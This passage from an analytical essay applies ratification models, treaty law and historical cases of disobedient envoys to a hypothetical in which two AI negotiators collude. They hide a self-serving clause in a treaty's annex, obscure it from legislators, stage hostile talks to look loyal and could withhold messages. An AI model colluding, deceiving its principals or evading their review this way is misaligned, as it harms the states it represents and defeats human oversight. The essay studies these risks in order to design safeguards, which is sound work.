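The range between 0.5 and 1 suits both negotiators but neither legislature. Roesch's *The Six-Party Talks* describes the same temptation for governments, treating each as the agent of some domestic principal. If a government would accept some of the deals the other side would accept, but its principal would accept none of them, Roesch expects the government to try to circumvent its principal. He applies this to American and North Korean policy on the North's nuclear programme from 1994 to 2008, and attributes the breakdown of agreements to changes in what the domestic principals would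 accept. An AI negotiator in the same position cannot avoid the ratification vote, so it gets round its principal by making the text hard to understand.

Legislators who know that this can happen will value any treaty less. If they think there is a probability q that the negotiators have hidden a clause with t = 1, the treaty is worth 50 − 40q to them on average, and they reject it if q is above 0.5. At q = 0.6 they would reject every treaty, including those with no hidden clause.

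A trusted expert who can read the text would help here. In *Trade Negotiations, Information and Domestic Politics*, Milner and Rosendorff (1996) modeled international bargaining with a ratification vote, in which domestic lobbies could inform a Congress that knew too little about the treaty. The lobbies' information made cooperation more likely, especially where it would not otherwise have happened. An expert has the same effect in the running example. At q = 0.6, legislators without an expert reject everything and get 30. With one, they approve the honest 40 percent of treaties and get 38 on average.

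But experts have their own interests. Research on the *ratification premium* in American arms control describes how leaders can buy the support of informed endorsers, who then signal to their colleagues that a deal is safe. Legislators can at least guess at the stake Milner and Rosendorff's lobbies have in the treaty. They would find it harder to guess an AI reviewer's goals, particularly if it came from the same supplier as the negotiator.

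### Refusing in the hope of a better text

Legislatures can often send a treaty back, so a single final vote is an extreme case. Suppose a rejected treaty has an even chance of returning in honest form and otherwise fails. Refusing is then worth 40, the average of 50 for an honest treaty and 30 for none. The legislators will accept nothing worth less, so t cannot exceed 0.25. If the chance of an honest return is r, the limit on t is 0.5(1 − r), so a legislature that was certain of getting an honest text would not accept the clause at all.

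The drawback of ratification is that half of the rejected treaties are never resubmitted. The negotiators will try to avoid rejection by staying just under the limit, but they may misjudge it.

A ratifier who sees that the other country would accept less might vote "no" and wait for a better offer. Putnam mentions this kind of calculation only in a footnote, as a possible reading of Senator Henry Cabot Lodge's opposition to the Versailles Treaty.

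The threat to renegotiate works only if someone outside the side deal, such as human diplomats or a different AI system, writes the next draft. If the same two negotiators write it and the legislature's second vote is final, they will offer t = 0.5 again, worth 30. The legislators can foresee this, so they gain nothing by refusing the first draft and pass t = 0.5 at once.

*Strategic Ratification*, by Humphreys, gives a more general model in which two negotiators take turns making offers and a ratifier must approve any agreement. A refusal leads to another round, and delay makes everyone worse off. Humphreys assumes that the ratifier prefers every possible agreement to none. She can still change the outcome if she would rather wait a round for one negotiator's offer than accept the other's now. If both negotiators would offer her the same thing, she has no reason to wait and no influence.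 On Putnam's logic, such a ratifier would always be irrelevant because she would always vote "yes".

One of Humphreys' examples, however, shows how a ratifier can gain ground even on an issue where the negotiators agree. The negotiators bargain over two issues, each on a scale from 0 to 1. On one issue, the first negotiator wants 1 and the second wants 0. On the other, both want 0. The ratifier wants 1 on both. The negotiators value an outcome next round at 40 percent of the same outcome today, while the ratifier values it at 99 percent.

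Without a ratifier, the second negotiator offers 0 on both issues and the first accepts. A ratifier rejects this offer because it would rather wait for the first negotiator to offer 1 on the contested issue. The second negotiator then has to improve the offer, and loses least by conceding 0.13 on the contested issue and 0.42 on the issue where the negotiators agree. Both negotiators are worse off than they would be without the ratifier.

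A patient legislature might therefore get a smaller t from two AI systems that still compete over missiles, because one of them might rather reduce t than concede on missiles. This would not work if the systems had privately settled the missile question as well. The legislature also has to be able to see t, since a system wins no votes by conceding on a term that legislators can't see.

### The Schelling conjecture

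The best-known theory of strict ratification is that it gives a state an advantage over the other in bargaining. Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a negotiator is stronger when the other side can see that he is unable to make concessions, for example because his legislature won't allow them. Political scientists call this the Schelling conjecture. Putnam's line from 0 to 100 illustrates it, because X gets less if Y's ratifiers demand more.

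Collusion can let one state's ratifiers demand more without reducing the other state's share. Suppose the negotiators can adjust the open division of the 100 units as well as t. X's ratifiers demand at least m for their state, and Y's demand at least n. The treaty is worth 100 − 80t to the two states together, and this must cover both demands, so the highest possible t is (100 − m − n)/80. If both demand 30, it is 0.5. If X's ratifiers raise their demand to 40, it falls to 0.375, and X gets 40 while Y still gets 30. X's extra 10 comes from value that the clause would have destroyed. But if X demands 60 and Y demands 45, even an honest treaty cannot satisfy both.

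Such a demand must also be believable. A legislature may announce that it will accept nothing below 40, but if rejecting a treaty worth 35 would leave the state with 30, it has reason to accept. A supermajority rule makes the announcement credible because it gives the decision to a more reluctant legislator. In *Ratification Requirement and Bargaining Power*, Haller and Holden (1997) model a large group that must bargain through an agent. They find that the group can win a larger share by requiring a supermajority to ratify, at the risk that a minority will reject a beneficial agreement.

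Suppose the legislators in both states disagree about how much having no treaty is worth, with estimates spread evenly from 20 to 40. A simple majority will approve a treaty worth 30. A three-quarters rule requires a treaty worth 35, which lowers the highest visible t from 0.5 to 0.375. But if circumstances change and an honest treaty is worth only 33, the three-quarters rule blocks it even though 65 percent of the legislators want it.

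Sethi and Yoo, in *Group bargaining*, also find that when two groups divide a fixed surplus, a group's total share rises with its supermajority threshold, regardless of the group's size. Actual thresholds vary a good deal. For European Union treaties, Britain required a simple majority in one chamber, while Germany required two thirds in both (Koenig and Slapin 2004).

Putnam notes that negotiators who knew the win-sets exactly would never bring home a treaty that was going to fail. Ratification therefore fails only when negotiators are uncertain about the win-sets, and Iida introduced this uncertainty in models published in 1993 and 1996. As Humphreys describes them, the ratifier in the 1993 model can choose her own minimum but can then only vote "yes" or "no". In the 1996 model, two states divide a sum, each ratifier has a minimum share that the country must receive, and the median ratifier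 decides. A treaty fails if the negotiators misjudge the median ratifier's minimum. The prospect of renegotiation makes that minimum harder to guess, because some voters will reject a treaty they would have accepted as final.

Uncertainty about what the legislatures will accept also restrains colluding negotiators. Suppose two systems with α = 0.1 think the legislatures are equally likely to demand 30 or 38. A clause of 0.5 would be worth 8 to each system if it passed and 3 if it failed, or 5.5 on average. A clause of 0.3 would pass in either case and be worth 6.8, so they choose 0.3. A legislature may therefore do better by not announcing the least it will accept. However, an honest negotiator would also have to guess, and some good treaties would fail.

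Mo (1995), in *Domestic Institutions and International Bargaining*, models a negotiator who decides whether to give a domestic agent a veto. The decision depends on what the foreign country knows and on how closely the negotiator and the agent agree. If the foreign country is unsure what the negotiator wants, the negotiator will not give a veto to an agent with very different preferences. Mo finds that a surprisingly large number of less extreme types still receive one, partly because granting the veto gives the foreign country information it would not otherwise have. With an AI negotiator, the choice of agent is a concern because a disloyal system that could recommend its own reviewer would have reason to pick one that tolerates t.

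A legislature can also be too strict to help its negotiator. *Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations* (Milner and Rosendorff 1997) models an executive negotiating a trade agreement that a legislature must ratify. Without elections, the executive can win foreign concessions by pointing to a hawkish legislature, but only if the legislature is not too hawkish. With an election, the executive can no longer predict the legislature's preferences perfectly, and deeper divisions between the executive and legislature make failure more likely and reduce the executive's influence abroad. Koenig and Slapin explain that once the two are too far apart, the bargain reflects the legislature's preferences more than the government's, which a state might welcome if it distrusts its negotiator.

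The empirical evidence for the simple theory is thin. Hug and Koenig (2002) observe that the case studies Putnam and two colleagues collected in 1993 found hardly any general support for it. The models give good reasons to expect certain effects, but governments should not rely on their exact numbers.

### Minimum terms in the negotiator's contract

A government can also bind its negotiator in advance through a contract. *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* (Cai and Cont, 2004) studies a seller who hires a delegate to bargain with a buyer. The seller cannot see how hard the delegate works and does not know what the good is worth to the buyer, but the delegate learns its worth on meeting the buyer. The contract is public and pays the delegate a commission only on the part of the price above a set minimum.

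If the good is worth s to the buyer, the minimum is z and the delegate can win a share r of the value above the minimum, the price will be z + r(s − z). For example, if s is 100 and r is one half, the price without a minimum is 50. With a minimum of 40, it is 70, because the delegate gains nothing from a sale at 40 and bargains only over the other 60. But a buyer who values the good at 30 can no longer buy it.

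These failures can be common. In a numerical example from Cai and Cont's 2001 working paper, the delegate fails to reach a deal 39 percent of the time, and about 16 percent of total surplus is lost. The seller still earns over 65 percent more than without the strategic minimum. Cai and Cont also find that minimum prices and incentives are substitutes when effort makes the delegate a better bargainer. The seller gives more capable delegates a lower minimum and a stronger incentive.

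Cai and Cont assume that the delegate and the buyer cannot collude, though they acknowledge that collusion is a real concern because the buyer could easily help hide some of the revenue. Even so, the seller has an advantage over a government, because money is easy to count. If the delegate must hand over at least 40, the seller gets at least 40 whatever the delegate and the buyer arrange. A government can enforce a demand for a treaty worth at least 40 only if it can measure the treaty's value, and when t is hidden, a treaty worth 10 looks the same as one worth 50.

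A ministry may instead judge its negotiator by its conduct, which creates another problem. In Cai (2000), *Bargaining on behalf of a constituency*, a group elects a representative to bargain with an outsider, and the relationship between the group and its representative makes the bargaining inefficient. As Cai and Cont explain, the representative faces re-election and can delay an agreement to convince voters that he is on their side. A ministry might likewise take long and bitter talks as proof of its AI system's loyalty. Two colluding systems could stage such talks, and could keep them going longer than human delegations, which get tired and want to go home.

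### Voting on parts, amendments and time limits

If the main problem is that legislators must take the whole package, they could be allowed to vote on each article separately. They could then strike out a visible clause that stood on its own, and t would fall to 0, but they could also strike out their own state's concessions. Suppose each state gives up a missile that is worth 10 to it and that its rival would value removing at 30. Both gain 20 from the exchange, which is how 30 becomes 50. If each legislature votes article by article, it will keep its rival's concession and delete its own, and no common text will remain.

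Putnam recounts that after Congress refused to abolish the American Selling Price, US officials concluded that piecemeal approval of trade agreements would hinder future negotiations. A 1974 act guaranteed a single yes-or-no vote. To reassure Congress, it also set up committees through which industries could consult the negotiators during the talks. An equivalent for AI negotiators would let specialists question the systems about successive drafts, so that people outside the ministry could read the annexes before the final vote.

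A narrower rule could remove side deals without undoing the states' exchange of concessions. Each legislature would privately mark the clauses it wanted to delete, and a clause would be deleted only if both had marked it. A missile concession would survive because one side wants it, but t, if visible, would be deleted because neither does. The negotiators could respond by putting t in an article that one state badly needed. The rule would also not stop a clause that neither legislature understood.

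Full amendment rights are more flexible because a legislature can rewrite an article and send it back to the other side. But each side will also try to improve its share, and the talks may collapse. If the chance of collapse is f, proposing an amendment to remove a clause of size t is worth 50 − 20f on average, compared with 50 − 40t for accepting the treaty as it stands. The legislature will therefore accept any t below f/2. With a 20 percent risk of collapse, clauses of up to 0.1 survive, reducing each state's payoff by as much as 4.

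None of these rules helps if the legislators cannot see the clause when they vote. Time limits can help if the clause does visible harm before the limit expires. Suppose the treaty would run for ten years. An honest treaty is worth 5 a year to each state, one with a hidden t = 1 is worth 1, and no treaty is worth 3. The clause brings each negotiator 1 a year. Under an expiry rule, the treaty lapses every two years unless both legislatures renew it, and an honest treaty has a 5 percent chance of failing at each renewal. Under staged entry into force, half of every provision applies for two years, and the rest follows only if both legislatures approve again. A refusal ends the treaty. In both cases, assume the legislatures discover the clause within two years and let the treaty end.

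| Rule | Value of an honest treaty | Value with the hidden clause | Negotiators hide the clause if α is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent treaty | 50 | 10 | 0.25 |
| Expiry every two years | 48.1 | 26 | 0.09 |
| Staged entry into force | 48 | 28 | 0.05 |

Either rule lowers each state's payoff by about 2 if the negotiators are honest and raises it by at least 16 if they are not. Both rules also lead some disloyal negotiators to act honestly. A system with α = 0.1, for example, would hide the clause in a permanent treaty but not in a temporary one, where it would gain too little before its state lost the benefits of agreement.

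Time limits can disrupt honest cooperation in other ways. *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* divides cooperation into a bargaining phase, in which states choose among many possible deals, and an enforcement phase, in which each is tempted to cheat. When an agreement expires, states must bargain again. Staging also raises the question of who must deliver first. Putnam points out that the Bonn agreement of 1978 had no provisions for sequencing, and that Germany and Japan irrevocably enacted their parts more than six months before Carter acted on oil prices, though he did keep his promise.

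Negotiators could also design a clause to outlast the time limit. A provision on disputes may have no effect until the first serious dispute, years later, and by then the legislatures would have renewed it several times without noticing anything wrong. Other clauses do immediate, permanent damage. If the treaty requires both states to destroy the equipment they could use to check each other, or to hand their weapons to a jointly built successor system as in *AI 2027*, a vote two years later may come too late. Carrying out the treaty in stages would help with these clauses only if the irreversible steps came last.

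## Treaty law on unauthorised, corrupt and secret agreements

Suppose both legislatures approve the treaty and, a year later, an engineer in X's foreign ministry works out what the dispute clause really does. X can ask Y to delete the clause. It harms both states, so Y has good reason to agree, and the parties to a treaty can change or end it at any time by consent. X needs a legal argument only if Y refuses.

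Y might refuse if the negotiators adjusted the open terms in exchange for the clause, as in the earlier example where X's negotiator conceded 7 units. Deleting the clause would leave X with 43 and Y with 57. Y would gladly give up the clause but would want to keep the 7 units, and X might recover them only by threatening to challenge the whole treaty.

The rules for such a challenge are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969. The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on international law, drafted most of it and explained its reasoning article by article in *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966). The United States never ratified the Convention but accepts much of it as customary law. The basic rules are fairly well settled for human negotiators, but how they apply to AI systems is open to argument, since no court is known to have ruled on it.

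### Whether an AI can represent a state

Under Article 7, a person represents a state in concluding a treaty if they produce "full powers", a document in which the state's competent authority names them as the state's representative. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers do not need one. An ambassador can adopt the text of a treaty with the host country without full powers, but needs them to give the state's final consent. States can also waive the document, and the Commission observed that they usually do so for less formal treaties.

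The drafters evidently had human beings in mind. Private law supports the same reading. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that a legal agent must agree to act for the principal and under its control, which software does not do. But the analogy is loose, and *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues against applying agency law directly to AI agents, treating it instead as a guide to the harms that designers should prevent.

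A state may still be able to bind itself through an AI that is not its representative. Article 11 allows states to express consent by any means they agree on. If the foreign ministers of X and Y exchange notes saying that a coded message from either system will count as final consent, X would have trouble later denying that such a message bound it. The authority would come from the ministers, and the AI would be an instrument, like a fax machine. A tribunal would probably find this arrangement easier to accept than an AI with full powers of its own.

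If an AI is merely its state's instrument, the state may be unable to use some of the Convention's protections, because those apply only when a "representative" has exceeded his authority or taken a bribe.

### Promises made without authority

Under Article 8 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an act by someone without authority to represent a state has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. In 1951 a delegate signed a convention on the names of cheeses for both Norway and Sweden, although he apparently had authority only from Norway. The convention required ratification and was later ratified, so his lack of authority no longer mattered. A state can also confirm an act implicitly, by relying on the treaty or behaving as though it were valid.

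If two AI systems privately agree on how they will decide future disputes, their agreement has no legal force under Article 8. This gives little protection, because the systems never planned to enforce it in court and can still decide the disputes as they agreed.

A clause in the treaty itself is different, because authorised officials consent to the text. Ratification gives a state the chance to catch anything its negotiator accepted without permission. According to the Commission, a state that ratifies the text also endorses those additions, so it cannot object later that the negotiator exceeded his authority. It can still claim error, fraud or corruption if it did not know the relevant facts when it ratified.

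Article 47 covers a negotiator who has authority to give final consent but ignores a specific restriction on that authority. The treaty still binds the state unless it had notified the other negotiating states of the restriction beforehand. The Commission wanted states to be able to rely on one another's negotiators without knowing their private instructions. X would therefore still be bound if it had written the restriction only into its AI's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work.

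X could protect itself by notifying Y that only a minister can give final consent, or that its system has no power to agree to anything outside the treaty text. X should send this notice directly to Y's foreign ministry, since a colluding system could withhold a message that passed through it. A notice about procedure reveals less than one about substance. For example, telling Y that the system may accept nothing below 40 would reveal X's minimum.

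National law offers less protection. Under Article 46, a state can invoke a breach of its own law on treaty-making to invalidate its consent to a treaty only if the breach was manifest and the rule was of fundamental importance. The Commission noted that negotiators do not question each other about their constitutional authority, and that most governments that raised constitutional objections wanted to escape the treaty for other reasons. It found no case in which the other party had accepted such a claim.

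A published constitutional rule that only a human official may commit the state might meet this test, but an internal ministry policy would not. If a legislature followed every procedure but misread the annex, the state has no claim under Article 46, because nobody broke the law on who may conclude treaties.

### Error, fraud and corruption

Error may be X's most promising ground, because it does not require wrongdoing by any state. Article 48 lets a state invoke a mistake about a fact or situation that formed an essential basis of its consent, and the Commission meant it to cover mistakes that both sides share. But almost all the recorded cases concern geography, and most of those involve maps. The Commission left out errors of law because it thought including them would "dangerously weaken the stability of treaties".

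Two governments make an error of fact if their treaty relies on a sensor that they wrongly believe can detect warheads. A ministry that overlooks that a clause sends every dispute to the two AI systems has instead misunderstood the text, and Article 48 probably does not help it.

X also loses the claim if its own conduct contributed to the error, or if the circumstances should have alerted it. The International Court of Justice's 1962 judgment on the temple of Preah Vihear went further and ruled out a plea of error by a party that "could have avoided" the mistake. The Commission left those words out because the rule would rarely apply if they were included. X would therefore not lose merely because somebody could have read the annex more carefully. But Y could answer that X contributed to the error by sending the system that drafted the annex.

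Fraud and corruption both require another state's involvement. Article 49 applies when another negotiating state's fraudulent conduct, such as false statements or other deceit, leads a state to conclude a treaty. Article 50 applies when another negotiating state has directly or indirectly corrupted a state's representative. The Commission stated that the corrupt acts must be imputable to the other state, so a representative's corruption alone is not enough. The acts must also be serious enough to influence the representative substantially, which excludes small courtesies.

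These articles fit cases where one state cheats another. Suppose Y's intelligence service tampered with the training of X's negotiator to make it accept a clause that benefited Y. X would have a good claim of fraud, and perhaps one of corruption if its AI counts as a representative. But the clause would not be a side deal, because Y wanted it. In a side deal, neither government has deceived the other or corrupted its negotiator, so neither article clearly applies.

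X could argue that Y is responsible for its system anyway. The Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility treat the conduct of an entity exercising governmental authority as the state's own, even when the entity disobeys instructions. On this argument, if Y's system offered X's system a larger role in the dispute body, Y offered the bribe. But the articles determine which state is responsible for a wrongful act, and a tribunal might not use them to decide whether consent to a treaty was valid.

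A claim of fraud faces a further problem because X's own system had information about the deal. If Y is responsible for its system's actions, Y can reply that the information X's system had counts as X's knowledge, so X was not deceived. This reply is weaker against a claim of corruption, since Article 50 exists to protect a state whose own representative betrayed it.

Even the corruption argument requires one negotiator to have induced the other to cooperate. If training led both systems to favour the clause from the start, there was no corruption. If a software supplier influenced both systems so that the treaty would require its products, X would have to show that Y was behind the supplier, because Article 50 covers only corruption by a negotiating state.

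The ground X can prove also affects how much of the treaty it can undo. Under Article 44, a victim of fraud or corruption can challenge either the whole treaty or only the affected clauses. In the basic example with t = 1, striking out the clause would raise the treaty's value to each state from 10 to 50, while cancelling the treaty would leave each with 30.

If X proves only an error confined to the clause, it can challenge only the clause, provided that the clause is separable and was not essential to Y's consent. Y would struggle to call the clause essential because Y did not understand it either. If X could challenge only the clause, it would not recover the 7 units. However, the Convention also requires that continuing with the rest of the treaty not be unjust, and X might argue that it would be, because it had given up the units in exchange for the clause. The Commission expected the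 negotiating record to help show which clauses were essential, but here that record would consist largely of messages between the two colluding systems.

None of these grounds cancels a treaty automatically. X has to object, and under Article 45 it can lose the right to do so if it learns the facts and carries on as before.

Until a legal challenge to a hidden clause succeeds, AI could make the clause harder to escape. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes agents that generally follow a state's instructions but refuse to violate a designated treaty. If the proposal worked, the agents would apply a hidden clause as faithfully as the rest of the text, and might refuse a government's order to ignore it. *Mind The Gap* (2026) disputes that a language model can weigh legal risk as a human judge would.

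### Duties to disclose

Disclosure rules could help a state find a harmful clause before it needs a legal remedy. Article 102 of the UN Charter requires member states to register their treaties with the UN Secretariat, which publishes them. A party to an unregistered treaty cannot invoke it before a UN organ, including the International Court of Justice. This discourages governments from making secret treaties that they might later want to rely on in court, but it does not deter two AI negotiators with a private understanding, because they have no reason to take it to court. A hidden term would reach the Secretariat with the rest of the annex, and anyone reading it there might miss its effect, as the ratifiers did.

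In the United States, the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972, which appears in the U.S. Code as *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions*, requires the secretary of state to send Congress the texts of new international agreements every month. Since a 2022 amendment, those texts must include any annexes, side agreements and side letters concluded in conjunction with the main agreement, whatever their titles. Officials must also put the substance of oral international agreements in writing.

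The amended act also covers non-binding instruments that could significantly affect foreign policy, or that the chair or ranking member of either congressional foreign affairs committee asks about in writing. In April 2025 the ranking member of the Senate committee used this power to seek the terms of an arrangement with El Salvador to detain people removed from the United States. The State Department included the diplomatic notes in its May report.

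An arms-control understanding could still fall outside the act, which excludes non-binding instruments made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. That exclusion might cover an arrangement to share sensor data. The Congressional Research Service also notes in *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) that the duty to write down oral agreements may not extend to non-binding ones.

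Compliance is also a problem. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the State Department make its reports more timely and complete. The publisher of *Lawfare*, an online publication on national security law, has sued the department over late and missing texts, and a federal court allowed the case to proceed in August. If outsiders can force publication, more specialists will be able to look for hidden terms.

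The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015 has a narrower subject but broader requirements. It covers any agreement related to Iran's nuclear programme that commits the United States to act, whether or not the agreement is legally binding. The president must submit the agreement to Congress within five days, with annexes, side agreements and "technical or other understandings". The secretary of state must assess whether the United States can verify Iran's compliance, and the president may not relax statutory sanctions during a 30-day review. A similar law for an arms treaty would give legislators the technical annex and an official assessment of what inspectors could check.

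In June 2026, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum that included nuclear commitments. The White House sent the memorandum to Congress, but Vice President Vance also spoke of "gentlemen's agreements", some written and some oral, and the envoy Steve Witkoff reportedly mentioned a side letter about inspections. Writing in Small Wars Journal, the law professors Duncan Hollis and Orde Kittrie found no public sign that Congress had received this additional material (*Why Hasn’t the Trump Administration Complied with the Law*, 2026).

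The Treasury also eased oil sanctions four days after Congress received the memorandum. Hollis and Kittrie considered this easing inconsistent with the act. The Treasury soon reversed it (Alpert, *Expert Q&A*, 2026). The administration appeared to rely on an unpublished Justice Department opinion that some or all of the act's requirements did not apply. Before the signing, the Congressional Research Service explained in *Possible U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026) that if an administration decided it need not submit an agreement, it could waive sanctions without waiting for a review, unless Congress passed new legislation.

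A mandatory review can also obstruct a deal a government wants to carry out quickly. Just Security's *Time to Repeal INARA and Move Forward with the Iran MoU* (2026) argues that the review's waiting period kept the United States from lawfully providing the immediate sanctions relief it had promised, and so endangered an agreement to end the war.

In the Iran case, the American government knew what its negotiators had agreed and could have told Congress. A government whose AI negotiator has made a side deal may be unable to report it because it does not know the deal exists. If the two systems merely anticipated each other's choices, even disclosing every document and message would not reveal the understanding.

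## How human negotiators have departed from their instructions

For more than two centuries, governments have dealt with negotiators who accepted terms without permission. Five cases between 1809 and 1992 are well documented. They are only analogies to side deals, because there is no sign that two negotiators knowingly harmed both states for private gain. The sample is also biased, since historians can't study secret bargains that nobody uncovered.

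### Erskine drops three conditions, 1809

In 1809 Britain was at war with Napoleon and restricting American trade with the Continent through decrees called Orders in Council. The United States had banned trade with both Britain and France. George Canning, the British foreign secretary, wrote to David Erskine, his minister in Washington, that Britain would withdraw the Orders on three conditions. The United States had to reopen trade with Britain while keeping the ban on France, renounce any wartime trade with enemy colonies that had been closed to it in peacetime, and accept that the Royal Navy could seize American ships that broke the ban on France. Canning wanted "distinct and official recognition" of all three.

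Erskine got none of them in that form. The American secretary of state, Robert Smith, told him that the president could not bind Congress to the first, that the second belonged in a formal treaty, and that no president could let a foreign navy enforce American law. Smith added that the last two hardly mattered while the ban on trade with France stood. Erskine accepted this, and on 18 and 19 April the two men exchanged a few short notes in which Erskine promised that Britain would lift the Orders on 10 June. President Madison agreed to reopen trade without asking to see Erskine's instructions.

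Canning had told Erskine that he could show the Americans the whole despatch. If he had done so, Smith would have seen at once that Erskine had no authority to waive anything. But Erskine was the only person in Washington who could produce the despatch, and he was departing from it.

The British government learned what had happened from Erskine's own reports, which arrived on 22 May. Three days later, according to Hansard, Earl Bathurst told the House of Lords that the arrangement was unauthorised, and the government soon recalled Erskine. By the French minister's count, 1,200 ships had already left American ports because of the promise. Lord Liverpool said that Britain would exempt ships that had sailed relying on it. Earl Grey warned that Americans might still suspect a trick to gain "a little temporary advantage".

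The government may have had another reason, besides disobedience, for disowning the deal. British merchants were protesting that cheap American sugar, cotton and coffee would ruin their trade with the Continent.

People disagreed about whether Erskine had disobeyed in any way that mattered. In Hansard's *Dispute with America*, a debate from May 1810, a critic of Canning concedes that Erskine broke the letter of his instructions but thinks he kept to their spirit. The critic blames Canning for setting conditions without regard to what an American president had the power to grant. Canning replied that Erskine had violated both letter and spirit. Erskine defended himself by saying he thought London cared about the result more than the form. The notes he signed cannot show whether he was right about the result and wrong about the form, or whether he wanted peace with the United States (his wife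 was American) and read his instructions accordingly.

### Trist ignores his recall, 1847–48

President James Polk sent Nicholas Trist, the State Department's chief clerk, to Mexico in the spring of 1847 to end the war there and obtain territory. Polk soon distrusted Trist. Trist had forwarded a Mexican border proposal that Polk thought he should have rejected immediately, and he had befriended General Winfield Scott, whom Polk suspected of wanting to be president. Polk recalled Trist in early October. The order took about six weeks to arrive, and Trist ignored it. He believed Mexico's new government would meet Polk's terms if he had more time. He also feared a successor would demand more than Mexico could accept and leave the United States fighting a long guerrilla war.

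Polk found out because Trist sent him a sixty-five-page letter explaining himself. It reached Washington in mid-January, too late for a reply to stop the signing on 2 February.

Trist later said that he had wanted a treaty "as little exacting from Mexico" as his own country would accept, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 1848 Treaty of Guadalupe Hidalgo* (2026). On Putnam's line, where state Y's ratifiers would accept anything from 30 to 100, Trist corresponds to a negotiator for Y who aims for 30. Such a negotiator uses his knowledge of his own side's win-set to benefit the other side, and he can do this without hidden terms.

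Even so, the treaty gave Polk everything in Trist's original instructions, including California, for $15 million. Polk now wanted more land, but opposition to the war was rising. He told his cabinet that if he rejected a treaty made on his own terms, Congress would probably refuse him men and money to continue, and he might then lose the territory he had been offered. He sent the treaty to the Senate because the alternative looked worse, which is also why Romer and Rosenthal's voters accept a budget that is too large. The Senate struck out a guarantee of Mexican land grants, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, the Treaty of Guadalupe Hidalgo is signed*. It then approved the treaty by 38 votes to 14, as Annenberg Classroom's *Treaty of Guadalupe Hidalgo Ends Mexican War* reports.

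Polk wrote in his diary that Trist ought to be "severely handled" if any law allowed it. Polk refused to pay Trist's salary or expenses, and Trist lost his job and fell into poverty. Congress reimbursed Trist almost two decades later. Trist had defied the president, but the senators, who could have rejected the treaty, wanted it. Whether he betrayed his principal therefore depends on whether that principal was the president or the Senate.

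### Two emperors at Björkö, 1905

On 24 July 1905 Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany and Tsar Nicholas II of Russia signed a treaty of alliance at Björkö, off the coast of southern Finland. Neither ruler had a superior, so neither had instructions to break, but their ministers acted as ratifiers in Putnam's broad sense. The treaty would have neutralised Russia's 1894 alliance with France, according to *Dreams of a German Europe* (McLean, 2003). The Russian foreign minister, Vladimir Lamsdorf, told the tsar that he could not promise the same thing to two governments with opposed interests. Lamsdorf and the statesman Sergei Witte persuaded the tsar to back out, according to *Nicholas II, Wilhelm II and the 1905 Treaty of Björkö*, an article on a website devoted to the tsar.

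The German chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, also refused to sign. Wilhelm had ignored his own Foreign Office's advice and added an amendment that limited the alliance to Europe. Wilhelm protested to his cousin, "What is signed, is signed!" But the treaty never took effect.

Two men reached this agreement in private and officials on both sides rejected it, so it superficially resembles a side deal more than anything Erskine or Trist did. But the officials objected for different reasons. Lamsdorf objected that the alliance conflicted with the French one, and Bülow that it covered too little of the world. The two governments did not want to delete the same clause. Rejection by both governments is therefore poor evidence of collusion unless they object to the same thing.

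### A walk in the woods, 1982

Paul Nitze led the American delegation at the Geneva talks on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, which opened in November 1981. His instructions contained the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its planned deployment of Pershing II ballistic missiles and ground-launched cruise missiles in Western Europe if the Soviet Union dismantled its SS-20s and its older missiles of similar range. Nitze thought this a good opening position but did not expect the Soviets to accept it. He also had authority to explore "any possibility of significant movement" with his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, according to *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, a chapter of the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*.

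Nitze interpreted that authority broadly. In July 1982 the two men went for a walk in the hills near Geneva and read through four papers that Nitze had prepared, none of which the White House or the State Department had cleared. In the first, Nitze argued for a complete package. The second set out assumptions, among them that Moscow would never agree to zero. The third offered possible concessions to Soviet concerns, and the fourth listed fifteen elements of a compromise. Under that compromise, the Soviet Union would reduce its SS-20s, and the United States would give up the Pershing II and deploy only cruise missiles.

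Nitze reported the conversation himself. The next day he telephoned Eugene Rostow, the head of the US arms control agency, and he briefed the national security adviser before the end of the month. Richard Boverie, a member of the adviser's staff, wrote that the ideas could lead to an early agreement if the president chose to drop the zero option. But he wrote that Nitze had "gone far beyond his instructions", and he worried that other officials would follow Nitze's example.

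The outcome depended partly on who was in town. Thomas Graham, a lawyer on Nitze's delegation, describes what happened in ADST's *Paul Nitze and A Walk in the Woods* (2016), a collection of diplomats' recollections. The Joint Chiefs of Staff at first favoured the deal, and Ronald Reagan was inclined to like it, while Richard Perle, the Pentagon official behind the zero option, was away. When Perle heard of the plan, he had the secretary of defense ask for another meeting, where Reagan rejected the plan.

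Peter Swiers, a State Department official who opposed the deal, objected that if each side could keep some mobile missiles, inspectors would struggle to tell permitted ones from hidden ones. Under a complete ban, a single sighting would prove a violation. He thought the same problem applied to the American cruise missiles. Weak verification can hurt both states, like the term t in the running example. Nothing suggests that Nitze or Kvitsinsky wanted it. They had designed a compromise that each might persuade his own government to accept, and people who had not been on their walk in the woods noticed the verification problem.

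Moscow also rejected the formula. Edward Rowny, who led the parallel talks on long-range weapons, says in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that Moscow did so before Washington had decided. Nitze kept his job, but Rostow lost his the following winter, and the *New York Times* named the walk as one of the reasons.

A second private conversation, in the autumn of 1983, caused more trouble. Time's *A Soviet Walkout* reports that on 17 November Soviet ambassadors in five West European capitals delivered letters claiming that Nitze had made a new proposal to cancel NATO's entire deployment if Moscow reduced its SS-20s in Europe to 120. In fact, Nitze had been instructed the day before to reject a Soviet offer. The letters came days before the West German parliament was due to vote on the missiles. Secretary of State George Shultz stood by Nitze, and the parliament approved the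 deployment on 22 November. The accusation was shrewd because Nitze had exceeded his instructions once before.

### Blair House, 1992

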